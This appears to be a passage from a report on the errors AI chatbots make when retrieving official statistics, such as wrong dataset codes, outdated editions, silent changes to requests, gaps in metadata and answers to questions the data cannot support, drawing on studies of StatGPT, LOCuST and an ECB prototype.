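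Asking another model to check the query may not catch a wrong code. When given the right tables, all four models chose wrong codes on the same 45 of 307 English questions. Lageweg and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in matching the question to the codes, whichever model does it. Some of the questions may also have been unclear. Software generated the queries, GPT 4.1 suggested a question for each, and four experts checked or rewrote the questions. Still, the English questions tended to include more detail than a real user would give, so everyday requests could be harder.

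Models also struggle when they have to calculate a statistic instead of looking it up. *Trusting your LLM*, a Mathematica study, tested models on 35 tasks using individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. To estimate a figure for the population, a model had to select the right records and weight each one by the number of people it represents. Even with access to the data and the ability to run code, models got only 75 to 92 percent of the descriptive tasks right. A published table avoids this problem because the statistical office has already done the calculation.

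### Connecting ordinary chatbots to data

In 2024, Google linked its Gemma models to Data Commons, its database of public statistics, to create DataGemma. Google has since released a Data Commons server that other AI agents can query, so users don't need a specially trained model.

Such servers often use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to outside data and tools. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* program is adapting the protocol for development data and improving the descriptions of the data. In a paper for a UN meeting, the World Bank noted that chatbots often take official figures from secondary sources instead of a live database. The program's work could help with this problem.

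A direct connection can still return a figure from the wrong edition. The *imf-mcp-server*, built by the independent developer cyanheads, gives access to hundreds of IMF datasets. Past editions, such as the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook*, are separate datasets that the server lists only on request. If a user asks what the IMF forecast in October 2025, a model could easily query the current edition and return a later figure.

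### Unclear requests and poor descriptions

A system that detects an unclear request can ask the user what they mean. In an example from StatGPT's user guide, someone asks for Japan's government debt in 2023. The chatbot offers two datasets and recommends the *World Economic Outlook* for a general overview. Offering a choice is better than silently picking a dataset, but the other option is misleading. It covers "portfolio investment in government debt securities", and the chatbot then asks in which countries Japan holds those investments. The figures therefore seem to show other governments' debt held by Japanese investors, not what Japan's government owes.

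A system can also change a request to fit the data. *From Natural Language to Structured Solr Queries using LLMs* (2024) describes a tool that turns questions into database filters. In the paper's example, the tool turns a question about industrial particle pollution in May 2015 into a filter for the second quarter of 2015. A quarterly figure may be the closest one available, but a user who doesn't notice the change will mistake it for the May figure.

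The choice of series depends on metadata, the descriptions of what each figure measures, its unit and the period it covers. Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn in Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* that gaps in metadata can lead a system to treat "inflation" as whichever indicator is easiest to find. Lageweg and colleagues give similar examples from the Netherlands, where one table may count biomass as green energy while another leaves it out, and where the method for calculating electricity prices in the consumer price index changed in 2023. Even a better model can't reliably work out such differences if the metadata don't mention them.

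### Missing data and misleading commentary

Querying a database directly doesn't help if it lacks the necessary data. In July 2025, StatGPT had no connection to the UK sources that Nellis and Furness wanted to test. The *World Economic Outlook* couldn't have supplied the figures for their question about 1973, because its growth rates are annual and they wanted quarterly ones. The right response would have been to decline, or to give the annual rate and clearly label it as annual.

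Systems don't always decline when they should. The ECB's prototype responded to 31 of the roughly 80 off-topic questions, some of which were about datasets that don't exist, by pointing users to data. LOCuST doesn't measure this problem because its test questions all have answers. Conversable Economist reports that Tebrake and colleagues want to improve coverage with a "Global Trusted Data Commons", an index of official statistics that AI systems could use. A larger index would let systems answer more questions, but it would also contain more similar series that they could confuse.

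The model can also misdescribe a correct figure. One LOCuST example asks for the average number of pupils at small Roman Catholic primary schools in the Netherlands in 2003 and 2004. The query returns 13,755, which is the total enrolment at all such schools, averaged over the two years. A model could wrongly present this as the average size of a school, although "small" here means fewer than 101 pupils.

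A summary may also leave out information the reader needs. The OECD warns that the reference period, a note about revisions or the name of the statistical office can be dropped before a figure reaches the user. For the G7 request, a model could correctly report growth of 0.0 percent in Germany without mentioning that the figure was a forecast.

There is little evidence on how often such errors occur. Petracca and colleagues listed six kinds of invented or inappropriate content to look for, including false claims about the ECB and made-up numbers. They had preliminary results for only one kind, referring users to data outside the ECB's portal, and found very few cases of it in the prototype's answers.
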